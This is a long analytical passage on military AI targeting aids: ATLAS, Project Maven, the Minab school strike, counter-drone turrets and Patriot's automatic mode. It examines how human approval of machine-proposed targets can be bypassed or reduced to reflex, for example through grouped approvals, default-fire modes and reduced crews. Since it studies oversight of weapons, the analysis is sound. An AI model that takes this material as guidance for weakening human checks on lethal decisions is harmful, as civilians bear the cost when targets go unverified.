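The prototype combined the ATLAS software with a 50 mm cannon in an unmanned turret. C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the demonstration at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, and Breaking Defense reports what the engineers had said a year earlier about the crew's options. The sequence below draws on both accounts.

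| Step | What the machine does | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | An infrared sensor on the turret keeps rotating, and software searches its images | Turn ATLAS off, watch the same images or search by eye |
| List | Software puts a close-up of each "object of interest" on the left of a touchscreen | Add objects or delete them |
| Choose | Waits | Touch any picture, in any order, or none |
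| Aim | Turns the gun to the centre of the object and recommends ammunition and a single shot or a burst | Change the ammunition and settings, or break off |
| Check | Shows the view along the gun | Judge what the object is and whether it is hostile |
| Fire | Fires when the operator presses the switch | Hold fire |

In an Abrams tank today, the commander scans for threats and picks one for the gunner. The gunner puts the crosshairs on it, selects a weapon, tells the computer which ammunition is loaded, measures the distance with a laser and fires. ATLAS automates nearly all of this, leaving the crew to choose the target and make the final check.

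The operator chooses a target from the list using a still image from the scanning sensor, then checks it through the gun's sight, which is the most detailed sensor the crew has. An operator who fires based on the still image alone has skipped the better view, and the vehicle may have moved or somebody may have got out of it since the software took the picture.

A reporter for Breaking Defense tried the system with the firing control disabled. The software listed dummy infantry, dummy vehicles and a real pickup truck. When he selected the infantry, it chose a burst of explosive shells timed to go off among them, and for a vehicle it recommended one armour-piercing round. The recommendation therefore depends on the software getting the class right, but not on whose vehicle it is, so the system would presumably prepare the same shot for a farmer's pickup as for a militia's.

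The engineers were clear that the soldier had to make this judgment. Reago, the Army's night vision director, said the software might report a person who appeared to be carrying a weapon, and the soldier would have to work out whether that person was hostile. The engineers called the entries on the list "objects" because nobody had yet decided they were targets, though the engineers sometimes had to stop themselves from saying "target".

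General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, described the sequence without the operator's touch on the screen. In The National Interest's *The Bradley Fighting Vehicle Is Getting a Deadly Upgrade*, he said the algorithm decides whether something is a target, then turns the weapon to it and sets up the shot. He was probably summarising, but without that step, the gun would be pointing at something before any person had considered it.

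### Three targets in the time of one

The claim that ATLAS makes crews three times faster began as a requirement, which the Army set in February 2019, before it had a prototype. In the October 2020 Army video *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, Thompson (2020) claimed that crews could engage three targets in the time they normally need for one. Officials at the demonstration that month would not tell reporters how much faster ATLAS was than an ordinary crew.

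The Army published no timings with the video. It also didn't say when the clock starts and stops, which matters a great deal, as the helicopter experiments of the 1990s showed. A threefold gain is plausible for the mechanical part, since a computer can turn a turret and select ammunition faster than someone feeling for switches. It is less clear whether crews can also judge targets three times as fast.

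Suppose a crew takes 15 seconds to engage a vehicle manually, spending 12 seconds finding it, aiming and setting up the shot, and three deciding whether to fire. If ATLAS cuts the 12 seconds to two, the engagement takes five seconds and the claim is true. The crew can use the ten seconds saved to engage two more targets, with three seconds of judgment for each, or to spend 13 seconds deciding whether to fire on the first.

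Scharre, who had led the drafting of the 2012 directive, had the second use in mind when he told Quartz that ATLAS would ideally "maximize the amount of time for human response". The Army's slogan for the project was "time is a weapon", and its headline figure counts targets engaged, so a crew that spent all the saved time looking more carefully would show no improvement.

The decision took three of the 15 seconds and now takes three of the five. Making the engagement much faster would require shortening the decision, because the other steps take only two seconds in total.

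### The 98 percent figure

Murray was also the source of the claim that the software is 98% accurate. The National Interest quoted him as saying that 98% accuracy was "not unimaginable" if the Army trained the algorithm properly, on the right data, and nobody had corrupted the data. A later National Interest article by the same writer, *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*, omits these conditions and reports that the software can identify images of threats as much as 98% of the time.

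Murray compared the figure with flashcard tests from his day, when soldiers who could name close to 70% of the vehicles often became gunners. But a flashcard always shows a vehicle, so such a test can't measure how often the software marks a bush or misses a tank behind one. Neither article gives a false alarm rate, the number of vehicle types or the conditions of any test.

The Army's request to industry, from about a year before Murray's interview, is better evidence of how well the software worked. The Army asked for better detection and false alarm rates on infrared images, which it would have had little reason to do if the software were already 98% accurate in the field. It listed its difficulties as unpredictable surroundings, targets partly hidden or in tree lines, and a shortage of relevant data. Dougherty's panel and Ratches had described much the same difficulties years earlier.

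### What the soldiers tested

Starting in August 2020, the Army brought in small groups of soldiers to try ATLAS. By the time Breaking Defense visited, 44 soldiers had tried it, none with live ammunition. The Army's acquisition chief had tentatively scheduled a live-fire test for June 2020, but in late October it was still some weeks away.

Most of the soldiers used a virtual reality copy of the gunner's station. C4ISRNET's *Mixed-reality systems can bring soldier feedback into development earlier than ever before* (2020) describes a seat behind tall blue walls, a working copy of the touchscreen and a 3D-printed controller. The soldier wore a headset but could still see his own hands. The setup did not include the recognition software. "We're controlling how the algorithm performs," said Christopher May, the official in charge of the simulation. The trials therefore did not measure how well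 ATLAS finds targets.

The experiments were still a sensible way to find out how soldiers use such a system. The researchers deliberately gave some soldiers less accurate data to see whether the aid helped or hurt their performance. An army would need a similar test, with planted wrong cues, to measure automation bias. The Army does not appear to have published the scores, so it's unknown how many false marks the soldiers accepted.

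One result, reported in *Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities* (Snyder, 2021), was that soldiers who touched a picture in the list "could easily lose track of where they were scanning previously", because the system swung their view to the possible target. The engineers added a function that returns the view to its earlier position, and soldiers from the 3rd Infantry Division tried it in the next round of tests.

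Returning the view to where it was affects how well the human check works. Someone who loses his place each time he examines a mark leaves a gap in his own search, and could miss an unmarked enemy there. He can avoid this by examining fewer marks or by giving up his own search. Returning the view makes it easier to examine marks and keep searching. Snyder's article, which the Army published, doesn't report how much the fix helped.

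The last official record of ATLAS in use seems to be from autumn 2022. Soldiers tested it in California during five weeks of mock battles between opposing forces, according to the caption to an Army photograph, DVIDS's *Project Convergence 2022* (2023). The mock battles were a much more realistic test than a headset, but the caption gives no results beyond "a wide range" of capabilities.

### Removing the human step, or hollowing it out

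Russell objected that the Army could easily remove the approval step from ATLAS later, which made the system "lethal autonomy in all but name". He thought other countries would judge the United States by what its weapons could become, and would have less cause for alarm if it were also negotiating a ban on full autonomy.

Bob Stephan, the ATLAS project officer, answered that the firing pin never reaches the weapon unless the soldier presses a palm switch. Breaking Defense pointed out that a small motor could press the switch instead. The 2020 prototype made Russell's case a little stronger. Its turret was empty and its operator sat in another vehicle, connected by long cables, so the order to fire presumably travelled as an electrical signal. Removing the human step from such a gun might take only new software or a change of wiring.

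The engineers also replied that nobody wanted to. Ryan McCarthy, the Army's undersecretary, said a human was needed to understand the context and take the shot, and that he didn't foresee this changing in the near future. But about three months later Bruce Jette, the acquisition chief, told Breaking Defense how it might change. *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* (2019) reports that he had ordered an experimental automated turret using ATLAS. He imagined a person approving either each shot or five targets at once, which the gun would then attack in sequence.

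Jette insisted that the person would see some real image of each target, perhaps from a drone, and that the gun would fire only at the approved ones. The weapon might then still count as semi-autonomous under the directive, since an operator would have selected every target. But no one would check the targets through the gun's sight. If the gun needed four seconds for each target, it would fire at the fifth about 20 seconds after the approval, and by then the people in that vehicle might have climbed out to surrender.

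Russell saw a slippery slope, and wrote that with group approval "the algorithm is making the target recognition and firing decisions". That is accurate if the person glances at the list and approves it whole, but too strong if they examine all five pictures. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, welcomed the turret as a way to gather data on whether such algorithms can be trusted before anyone argues about which tasks to give them.

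Jette also planned to make the turret as fast as possible first, then add safety features and human controls before connecting it to a weapon. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objected that this went well beyond Scharre's comparison of ATLAS with a car's blind-spot warning. A practical objection is that designers who tune a system for speed and add the operator at the end will find that the operator is its slowest part.

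Russell also objected that human approval could become a reflex even if the Army always required it. He thought people should be "actively identifying targets rather than waiting for the machine to do it", and asked how the software would perform in the car park of a truck stop.

Scharre, who was friendlier to the project, agreed that this could happen but thought it depended on the display and the training. He thought crews would probably shoot when they shouldn't if the screen marked objects with bright red crosshairs, or if instructors taught them to trust the software over their own judgment. They would be more careful if the outlines were yellow and they were taught that a court-martial would hold them responsible for every civilian or comrade they killed. The Army's checkpoint study doesn't settle this, because it didn't compare different colours or different consequences for mistaken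 shootings.

The engineers replied that they had involved the soldier at several points, so that he would do more than press a button at the end. The crew can turn ATLAS off, search for targets themselves, edit the list and look through the sight. Army trainers would still teach them mainly to use their own eyes and ears.

This is a fair answer to the charge that the design reduces the crew to button-pushers, but all of these actions are optional. As far as the published descriptions show, nothing stops an operator from touching a picture and firing as soon as the gun stops moving. The system could require the operator to name the vehicle first, or keep the trigger locked until the sight had been on the object for a second or two. Either change would make it harder to fire by reflex, but would also worsen the project's results by its own measure of success.

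Smaller crews would weaken the check in a different way. In an Abrams, the commander and the gunner can both look at a target before the gunner fires. The Army hoped AI would let one person do both jobs, and Jette thought an automated turret might replace the loader and possibly the gunner and commander too. The Breaking Defense reporter doubted that one person could handle the gun while also making sense of all the information from drones and other vehicles. Combining the jobs would also leave one fewer person to notice that a target is a friendly tank.

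### Small drones that search for a squad

The Army does not appear to have announced that it fielded or cancelled ATLAS. ATLAS technology went into several other projects. NSWC Dahlgren Division (2021), a Navy weapons laboratory, described a neural network for the Army's next combat vehicle that finds and follows objects in video from the gun turret's cameras, again as an aid to the operator. The Navy paid for a study of putting the network on a ship's gun.

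The Army's C5ISR Center, one of the two organisations behind ATLAS, had meanwhile been working since 2019 with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on aided recognition for small drones. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes a trial at Fort Irwin in California during the Project Convergence Capstone 5 exercise. Normally a soldier flies the drone and watches its video. In the trial, the drone took off, flew to an area, searched it and sent back what it had detected, all without further human input. The results appeared on a map on the phone-like device that soldiers already carry.

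The drone could also circle a person and keep tracking him as he moved. Sergeant Brian Ward, a squad leader who took part, called it a game changer, "especially if you can choose which one to nominate and call for engagement". The squad still had to choose a target and ask someone to attack it. That step adds a confirmation, but the person who fires may have only the squad's report, which may be based only on what the drone showed.

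Mathew Wilson, who led the program, said in August 2025 that the automatic detections had been popular with soldiers "since AiTR has not yet been fielded". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the Longbow radar had been sorting vehicles for Apache crews since 1998. He probably meant software that recognises targets in camera images, which his centre works on. Even so, the admission is striking, coming nearly three decades after Ratches and his colleagues reviewed ten years of Army research.

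### Guns against drones

Small attack drones have given the Army a better reason to engage targets quickly than tanks did. In spring 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for aided target recognition for the remotely operated machine guns on American vehicles. Its request, *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement*, had a deadline of 15 May. The software should find drones without giving away the vehicle's position, distinguish threats from non-threats, keep false positives low against cluttered backgrounds and reduce the operator's workload. If the software fails, the gun must work as it did before.

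DIU wants the system to detect drones at about 600 metres and engage them no closer than about 100 metres. A drone flying straight in at 30 metres a second covers those 500 metres in under 17 seconds. In that time, the software has to classify the drone, the operator has to approve the engagement, and the gun has to aim and hit. If four drones arrive together, there are about four seconds for each, or about two if they fly twice as fast.

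The request includes the line "Must have human-in-the-loop functionality". This is firmer than anything in the amended ATLAS notice, but it doesn't require crews to use that functionality. A gun with one mode that waits for the operator and another that doesn't would meet the requirement, and a crew could switch to the second mode.

The directive might allow this without the senior review, because a drone is materiel and the exemption for supervised defences could cover such a gun. So DIU has asked for more human involvement than the directive seems to require for this job.

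Warrior Maven's *Autonomous weapons may fire without humans but only on defense* quotes Murray as saying in January 2021 that a human might have to make the first decision, but that he was not sure "any human can keep up" with a drone swarm. The same year, a Pentagon official named Pelini told reporters that policy required a human to authorise an engagement "at some point" in the decision cycle. According to DefenceTalk, he had also heard discussion of systems that would operate within set parameters when hundreds of drones attacked together.

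The Army is also testing a machine-gun turret that its maker calls autonomous. An executive of Allen Control Systems told Janes that the Army had awarded the company $1.5 million to fit its Bullfrog turret to combat vehicles. Roaten reports in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* that soldiers of the 1st Cavalry were to take part in a large live test in October 2026. The article does not make clear whether a soldier approves each shot, and a company has reasons to call its turret autonomous even if one does.

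Shorter engagement times are therefore weakening the demand for human confirmation, but mainly against drones. A wrong decision to fire on a drone usually destroys a machine, although bullets that miss may do harm where they land and the drone may belong to a friendly unit. For tanks and people, the formal position in the Army's projects has hardly changed since 2019. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led work on the Army's new combat vehicles, told The National Interest that enemies "may shoot on 'detect'" while Americans "shoot on 'identify'". He accepted that this could slow American crews down.

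The two cases may be hard to keep separate because they share equipment. DIU lists use against vehicles and "man-sized targets" as a secondary purpose of the same aid on the same guns. If the Army adds a mode that fires at drones without waiting, the software will probably also recognise people, and only a setting and the rules about who may change it would prevent that mode from being used on them.

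## Project Maven and cues for intelligence analysts

A gunner who accepts a cue can fire seconds later, but when an intelligence analyst accepts one, several other people may handle it before anyone fires, and some of them never see the image the analyst saw. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, began by producing cues for analysts and grew into a system that carries those cues through to a weapon.

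Project Maven started with a backlog of video, similar to the backlog of radar images that had limited Global Hawk in 2005. By 2017 the military had millions of hours of video. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes a case in which five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, said that adding 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

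Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, founded Project Maven in April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team*. The project's first task was to "augment or automate" the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, starting with software to detect objects, classify them and alert analysts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, wanted it to recognise 38 classes of object. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* quotes his hope that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Raising each analyst's output in this way is different from giving them more time to check.

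Cukor also said at the time that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". But Manson (2026) writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. The two statements are compatible, since software can help people find targets without choosing any. Still, anyone who heard only about sorting video would not have known that the cues were meant for targeting.

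### Boxes on drone video

Maven's first product drew boxes around objects in drone footage. In late 2017 the team took it to American special operators in Somalia, who disliked it. Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the software judged each video frame separately, so a box vanished whenever the software failed to recognise the object in the next frame. It also marked everything it could, and the flickering boxes distracted the people watching.

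*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that operators disconnected Project Maven's system. An earlier article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had reported strong praise from military users in the fight against Islamic State. Different units may have had different experiences, but people promoting a new program also have reasons to pass on praise first.

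The project then sent someone who understood video analysis to work alongside the operators and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, the software marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed, which persuaded some sceptics. Kraus reports that more than half of the software's detections were still wrong.

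Such a detector can be worth having during a raid, because an analyst needs only a glance to check a false mark, while a missed gunman may kill a soldier. It becomes dangerous if someone treats the mark as a reason to shoot.

A strike in Syria in October 2019 shows that correctly detecting a vehicle does not establish whether its occupants are combatants. While American forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Manson's book, reports that helicopters killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat told NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home.

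The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software made no error, because there was a vehicle. The commander had to judge in the middle of a raid whether the people in it were a threat, and got it wrong.

Shabibi also argues that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction and found no evidence that the software reduced it. The number of strikes that used Maven's detections is classified, so the rise is not proof that Maven caused the harm; commanders may have ordered more strikes. Because of the same secrecy, the claim that Maven made strikes more precise also lacks public evidence.

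### From a mark to a rocket launcher

Cukor wanted a digital map of the battlefield where a user could click a white dot, get its coordinates and send a weapon there. Google had worked on the early algorithms but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir then built most of what became the Maven Smart System. The system combines detections with maps, intercepted signals, the positions of friendly forces and other data, and passes strike requests between the people who handle them.

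From 2020, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system for artillery in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarises a Bloomberg account of an exercise that summer. Software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers in a command post agreed that it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher.

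That short version leaves out most of the people involved. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, lists the steps more fully but omits operational details because the military still uses the system. The table follows the tank through those steps. The column on what each person sees is partly inferred from the system's published functions.

| Step | Who acts | What that person sees | What that person decides |
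|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software | Nobody has looked yet | Nothing |
| Accept | Intelligence analyst | The satellite image with the mark on it | Whether the object is a tank |
| Validate | Targeting staff | Its location, friendly positions, other intelligence | Whether it is a lawful target, and how urgent |
| Assign | Staff who coordinate artillery | Available launchers and ammunition | Which unit should fire |
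| Approve | Commander, or an officer with delegated authority | The request and whatever evidence came with it | Whether to attack |
| Fire | Launcher crew | An order and coordinates | Whether the order is valid and the launcher ready |
| Assess | Intelligence analyst | New images of the place | Whether the strike worked |

The analyst and the commander both "confirm", but they confirm different things. The analyst identifies the object and has no authority to attack it. The commander takes responsibility for the attack and weighs its military value and the risk to civilians, but may rely entirely on others to identify the object. If an analyst wrongly accepts the software's labeling of a civilian truck as a launcher, the software's guess becomes a finding attributed to a person. Someone later in the process may then count the software and the analyst as two independent sources, even though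 the analyst examined the truck because the software flagged it.

The launcher crew, the last people to act before the strike, can check even less. They fire guided rockets at coordinates far out of sight and know the target only as a position on a map, whereas an Apache gunner or a drone pilot at least sees an image of it.

Software is also taking over some of these steps. In her interview with Hendrix, Manson said the system's developers had counted six points in the decision cycle where humans were involved. Computers were replacing humans at three of these points, and a human was becoming a supervisor at one. Commanders still made the final decision to strike. She based this on reporting from 2023 and 2024, so the count may have changed.

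General Chris Donahue, a former commander of the corps, agreed with Manson that Maven is a weapons system and said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". If Maven is a weapons system, it could not be exempt from Directive 3000.09 as software that only lists targets might be.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from the Georgetown study. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps needed about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. That cell is widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history.

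Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The study covers how the Army managed to develop the software and doesn't test the system's performance. It doesn't define "performance" or report any times or error rates. The corps also achieved its result in exercises against practice targets, whereas the cell of 2003 was fighting a war. Computers and communications had also improved over 20 years, so even a cell without target recognition would probably have needed fewer people than in 2003.

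A large saving in staff is still plausible. Without the system, the Army's artillery staff had no easy access to satellite images, and people moved data, permissions and ammunition requests between offices by hand. Much of the eliminated work was probably of this kind, and no judgment is lost by removing it. But some of those 2,000 people may have noticed when something was wrong. If 20 people handle as many targets in the same time, each target gets about a hundredth of the staff time it used to.

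The war in Ukraine was a harder test for the corps. From 2022 it used Maven to find Russian equipment and sent the locations to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid implying that the United States was selecting targets. According to Kraus, it sent 70 points on some days and 267 on its busiest. These figures don't show how many points were correct or how many the Ukrainians attacked.

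### How often the software was right

In February 2024 Bloomberg published figures from the 18th Airborne Corps on how well soldiers and Maven's algorithms recognised tanks. Soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, and the algorithms did so about 60% of the time. In snow, the algorithms' accuracy fell below 30%.

The snow result fits Manson's account of Ukraine, where the algorithms at first performed poorly with both snow and tanks. Engineers gathered more satellite images and retrained the software, sometimes overnight. It is unclear how many images the corps's comparison used, how sharp they were, and how often the software marked something that wasn't a tank. "Correctly identify" could refer to the share of tanks found or the share of labels that were right.

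If these percentages mean the share of tanks found, they also show why an army might want software that is worse than its analysts. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly across a large collection of images, and analysts have time to look at a tenth of the images. Working alone, they find 84 tanks. Software that scans every image marks 600 of the tanks, and if the analysts have time to check every mark and recognise 84% of the real tanks among them, they find 504. But on the images they would have examined anyway, they find about 50 tanks instead of 84, unless they also keep searching for themselves. In snow, where the software marks only 30% of the tanks, they would find about 252 across the collection and 25 on those images.

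The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, likewise says that algorithms can exceed people at finding objects "at scale, but not necessarily in accuracy". Operators in the Scarlet Dragon exercises seem to have understood this difference. Probasco reports that they switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy dropping, and that soldiers worked with developers to improve one that had got worse as the weather changed.

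The corps's figures are more than two years old. The developers have had time to retrain the software since then, and it is probably more accurate today, at least on common vehicles, but no newer measurement appears to be public. In March 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) still gave Maven's accuracy as roughly 60%.

Manson reports one later trial, for which developers retrained Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships from small drone boats. In 2025 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a demonstration in which the algorithms sometimes succeeded. Sea spray on the lens could make the software lose a ship it was tracking. Officials told her they would accept more errors at sea, where a missile that misses its target hits water, than in a city.

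### The system in 2025 and 2026

More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to a Pentagon official in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Most of them presumably never nominate a target. Every branch of the US military uses the system, and NATO acquired a version in spring 2025. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

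In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the change was due to take effect by the end of September. Kraus cites reports that the military used Maven in the operation that captured Venezuela's president and in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February.

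The Iran war is the largest use so far. US Central Command (CENTCOM) says it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and by early April the total had passed 12,000. According to Manson, CENTCOM confirms using "a variety of AI tools" but has not named them. Her sources identified the Maven Smart System and Anthropic's language model Claude. She adds that the number of strikes need not be due to AI, since planners can prepare a list of fixed sites such as air bases for years before a war.

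As Manson told Bateman, language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision; they don't find targets in images, as the software that draws boxes does. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets in the Iran campaign, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. A language model's summary of the evidence may influence a commander even more than a ranking does, because a commander who reads it sees only what the model kept.

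An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) repeats the last two figures as targets the system can "process", a much weaker claim, since processing a target may only mean putting it on a list. Both versions are about capacity, and the figures come from one unnamed official. In Iran, the United States averaged about 300 strikes a day over the first six weeks.

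Official statements about human approval are consistent. According to Infostart, Palantir says people always control target selection and approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, says humans keep final authority over what to attack and when. A CENTCOM spokesman quoted in NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) said that AI helps soldiers "make smarter decisions faster". None of these statements specifies how long an approval takes or what the approver must review.

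### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that 123 children were killed, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths in all. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, so most of what is known about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

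They described an error that began long before anyone used Maven. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. According to The New Indian Express, an analyst had noticed some of the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.

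Several later checks could have caught the mistake. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that no member of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, whose staff had been cut, reviewed the site. With Maven, staff prepared lists of proposed targets in minutes, rather than the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts. Some CENTCOM staff expected the system to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it apparently didn't.

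If the officials are right, this was an error of omission like those in the laboratory, except that the missing warning was in a record rather than an image. People took the lack of a warning to mean that a person or system had checked. A better vehicle detector would not have helped, because the error did not come from misidentifying a vehicle. Someone needed to check a recent picture to see what the site was now.

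According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or any gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was to blame. It has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it, and these have reportedly found some anomalies already. The tools may prevent another Minab, but they also give busy staff a new reason to assume that a target has already been checked.

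How much Maven contributed to the Minab strike is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that the system had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). No public evidence shows that software ordered the attack, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but an officer with full authority to approve a strike can still be relying on a record that has been wrong for years.

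### Seconds for each decision

Army leaders want their firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. One person making them all would have 3.6 seconds per decision. Twenty people working separately would have 72 seconds per decision, which is enough to compare an image with a map but probably not to find out what a building is used for.

The time for each decision is shortest at the stage with the fewest people. If staff dismiss 900 of the 1,000 and send the other 100 to a single commander, that commander has 36 seconds for each attack, assuming no other duties. The commander could delegate, but then more junior officers would be weighing the harm to civilians.

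The military replies that software takes over the searching and leaves people more time to judge. This can work, since an analyst who no longer spends an hour scrolling through empty desert could spend ten minutes of it on one doubtful building. A system that puts the map, the older images and the friendly positions on one screen also makes the check quicker. Some of Maven's supporters also argue that it would prevent mistakes. After an American drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one team member claimed that the victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Software might have spotted the children near the car, but the crew had also misread what the driver was doing, and software drawing a box around him would not have corrected that.

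Whether the saved time goes to checking depends on what commanders ask for. At Minab, officials said, the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to settle the target list, so the time saved on each target apparently went to striking more of them. This evidence comes from anonymous accounts of one campaign. But Kraus also quotes an officer describing how he approved the algorithm's proposals: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been clearing easy detections that other people would examine later, but if they assumed he had looked carefully, no one checked those detections carefully.

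Maven makes it easier than most weapons do to investigate how people review targets. It tags every piece of data, so the military's own records may show who accepted a target, what they opened first and how many seconds they took. The military has published the number of targets struck, and Manson has called for it to publish how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target.

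## What the approving operator decided in Patriot and Lavender

An officer who approves every target on a list by tapping "accept" has made a decision only if he could have reached a different answer. To do that, he needs information from outside the software, time to use it, the competence to judge it, freedom to refuse and responsibility for the result.

Information is independent if it can be right when the software is wrong, as with a radio report from a patrol that has seen the vehicle. A second look at the software's own image may not be independent, because whatever misled the software could also mislead the officer. Even with a "reject" button, an officer has little freedom to refuse in practice if his superior counts approvals or if he expects to die should he wrongly dismiss a threat. Responsibility gives him more reason to spend time checking, because he may have to explain his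 approval.

Other people narrow the operator's choice in advance by deciding which kinds of target the software looks for, how high a target must score, which targets come first and what happens if nobody responds. This default response matters most when people are busy. An operator who freezes prevents an attack if the weapon needs approval to fire, but permits one if it fires unless the operator objects.

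### One thousand proposed targets

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are correct. A careful checker rejects 80 of the 100 wrong targets and 45 of the correct ones. A hasty checker rejects 10 of the wrong targets and 9 of the correct ones.

| | No check | Hasty checker | Careful checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right targets rejected | 0 of 900 | 9 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
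| Targets approved | 1,000 | 981 | 875 |
| Wrong targets among those approved | 100 (10%) | 90 (9.2%) | 20 (2.3%) |

The hasty checker barely changes the software's error rate, yet an official could truthfully say that a human approved every target. The careful checker removes most of the errors but also rejects 45 real targets. How sceptical a checker should be therefore depends partly on how bad it is to attack the wrong person compared with missing the right one, which skill at checking cannot settle.

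At 20 seconds each, checking all 1,000 targets takes 5.6 hours, or about half of one person's 12-hour shift. At ten minutes each, it takes 167 hours, or a 12-hour shift for 14 people. The longer check is worthwhile only if the operator has something to examine besides the software's score, because looking at the score for ten minutes reveals no more than looking at it for 20 seconds.

Suppose the careful checker gets through only 400 of the targets before the attack is due. If the force drops the unchecked targets, it attacks 350, of which eight are wrong. If it attacks the unchecked targets as well, the total is 950, of which 68, or about 7%, are wrong. The checker worked equally well in both cases, so whoever set the default for unchecked targets is responsible for the other 60 errors.

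### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. Its computer classifies each track and shows it to the crew as a symbol on a screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

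Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception. The Army was very pleased with the results and kept using the mode after the war.

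On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight at them. They fired and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

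The computer's programmers had based its definition of an anti-radiation missile on the many types available around the world, so the definition was very broad, and the Tornado's descent fitted it. The board thought the definition should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Before firing, the crew checked the track by sending it an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. But the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as hostile, so the check gave the crew almost no new evidence about whether the classification was right.

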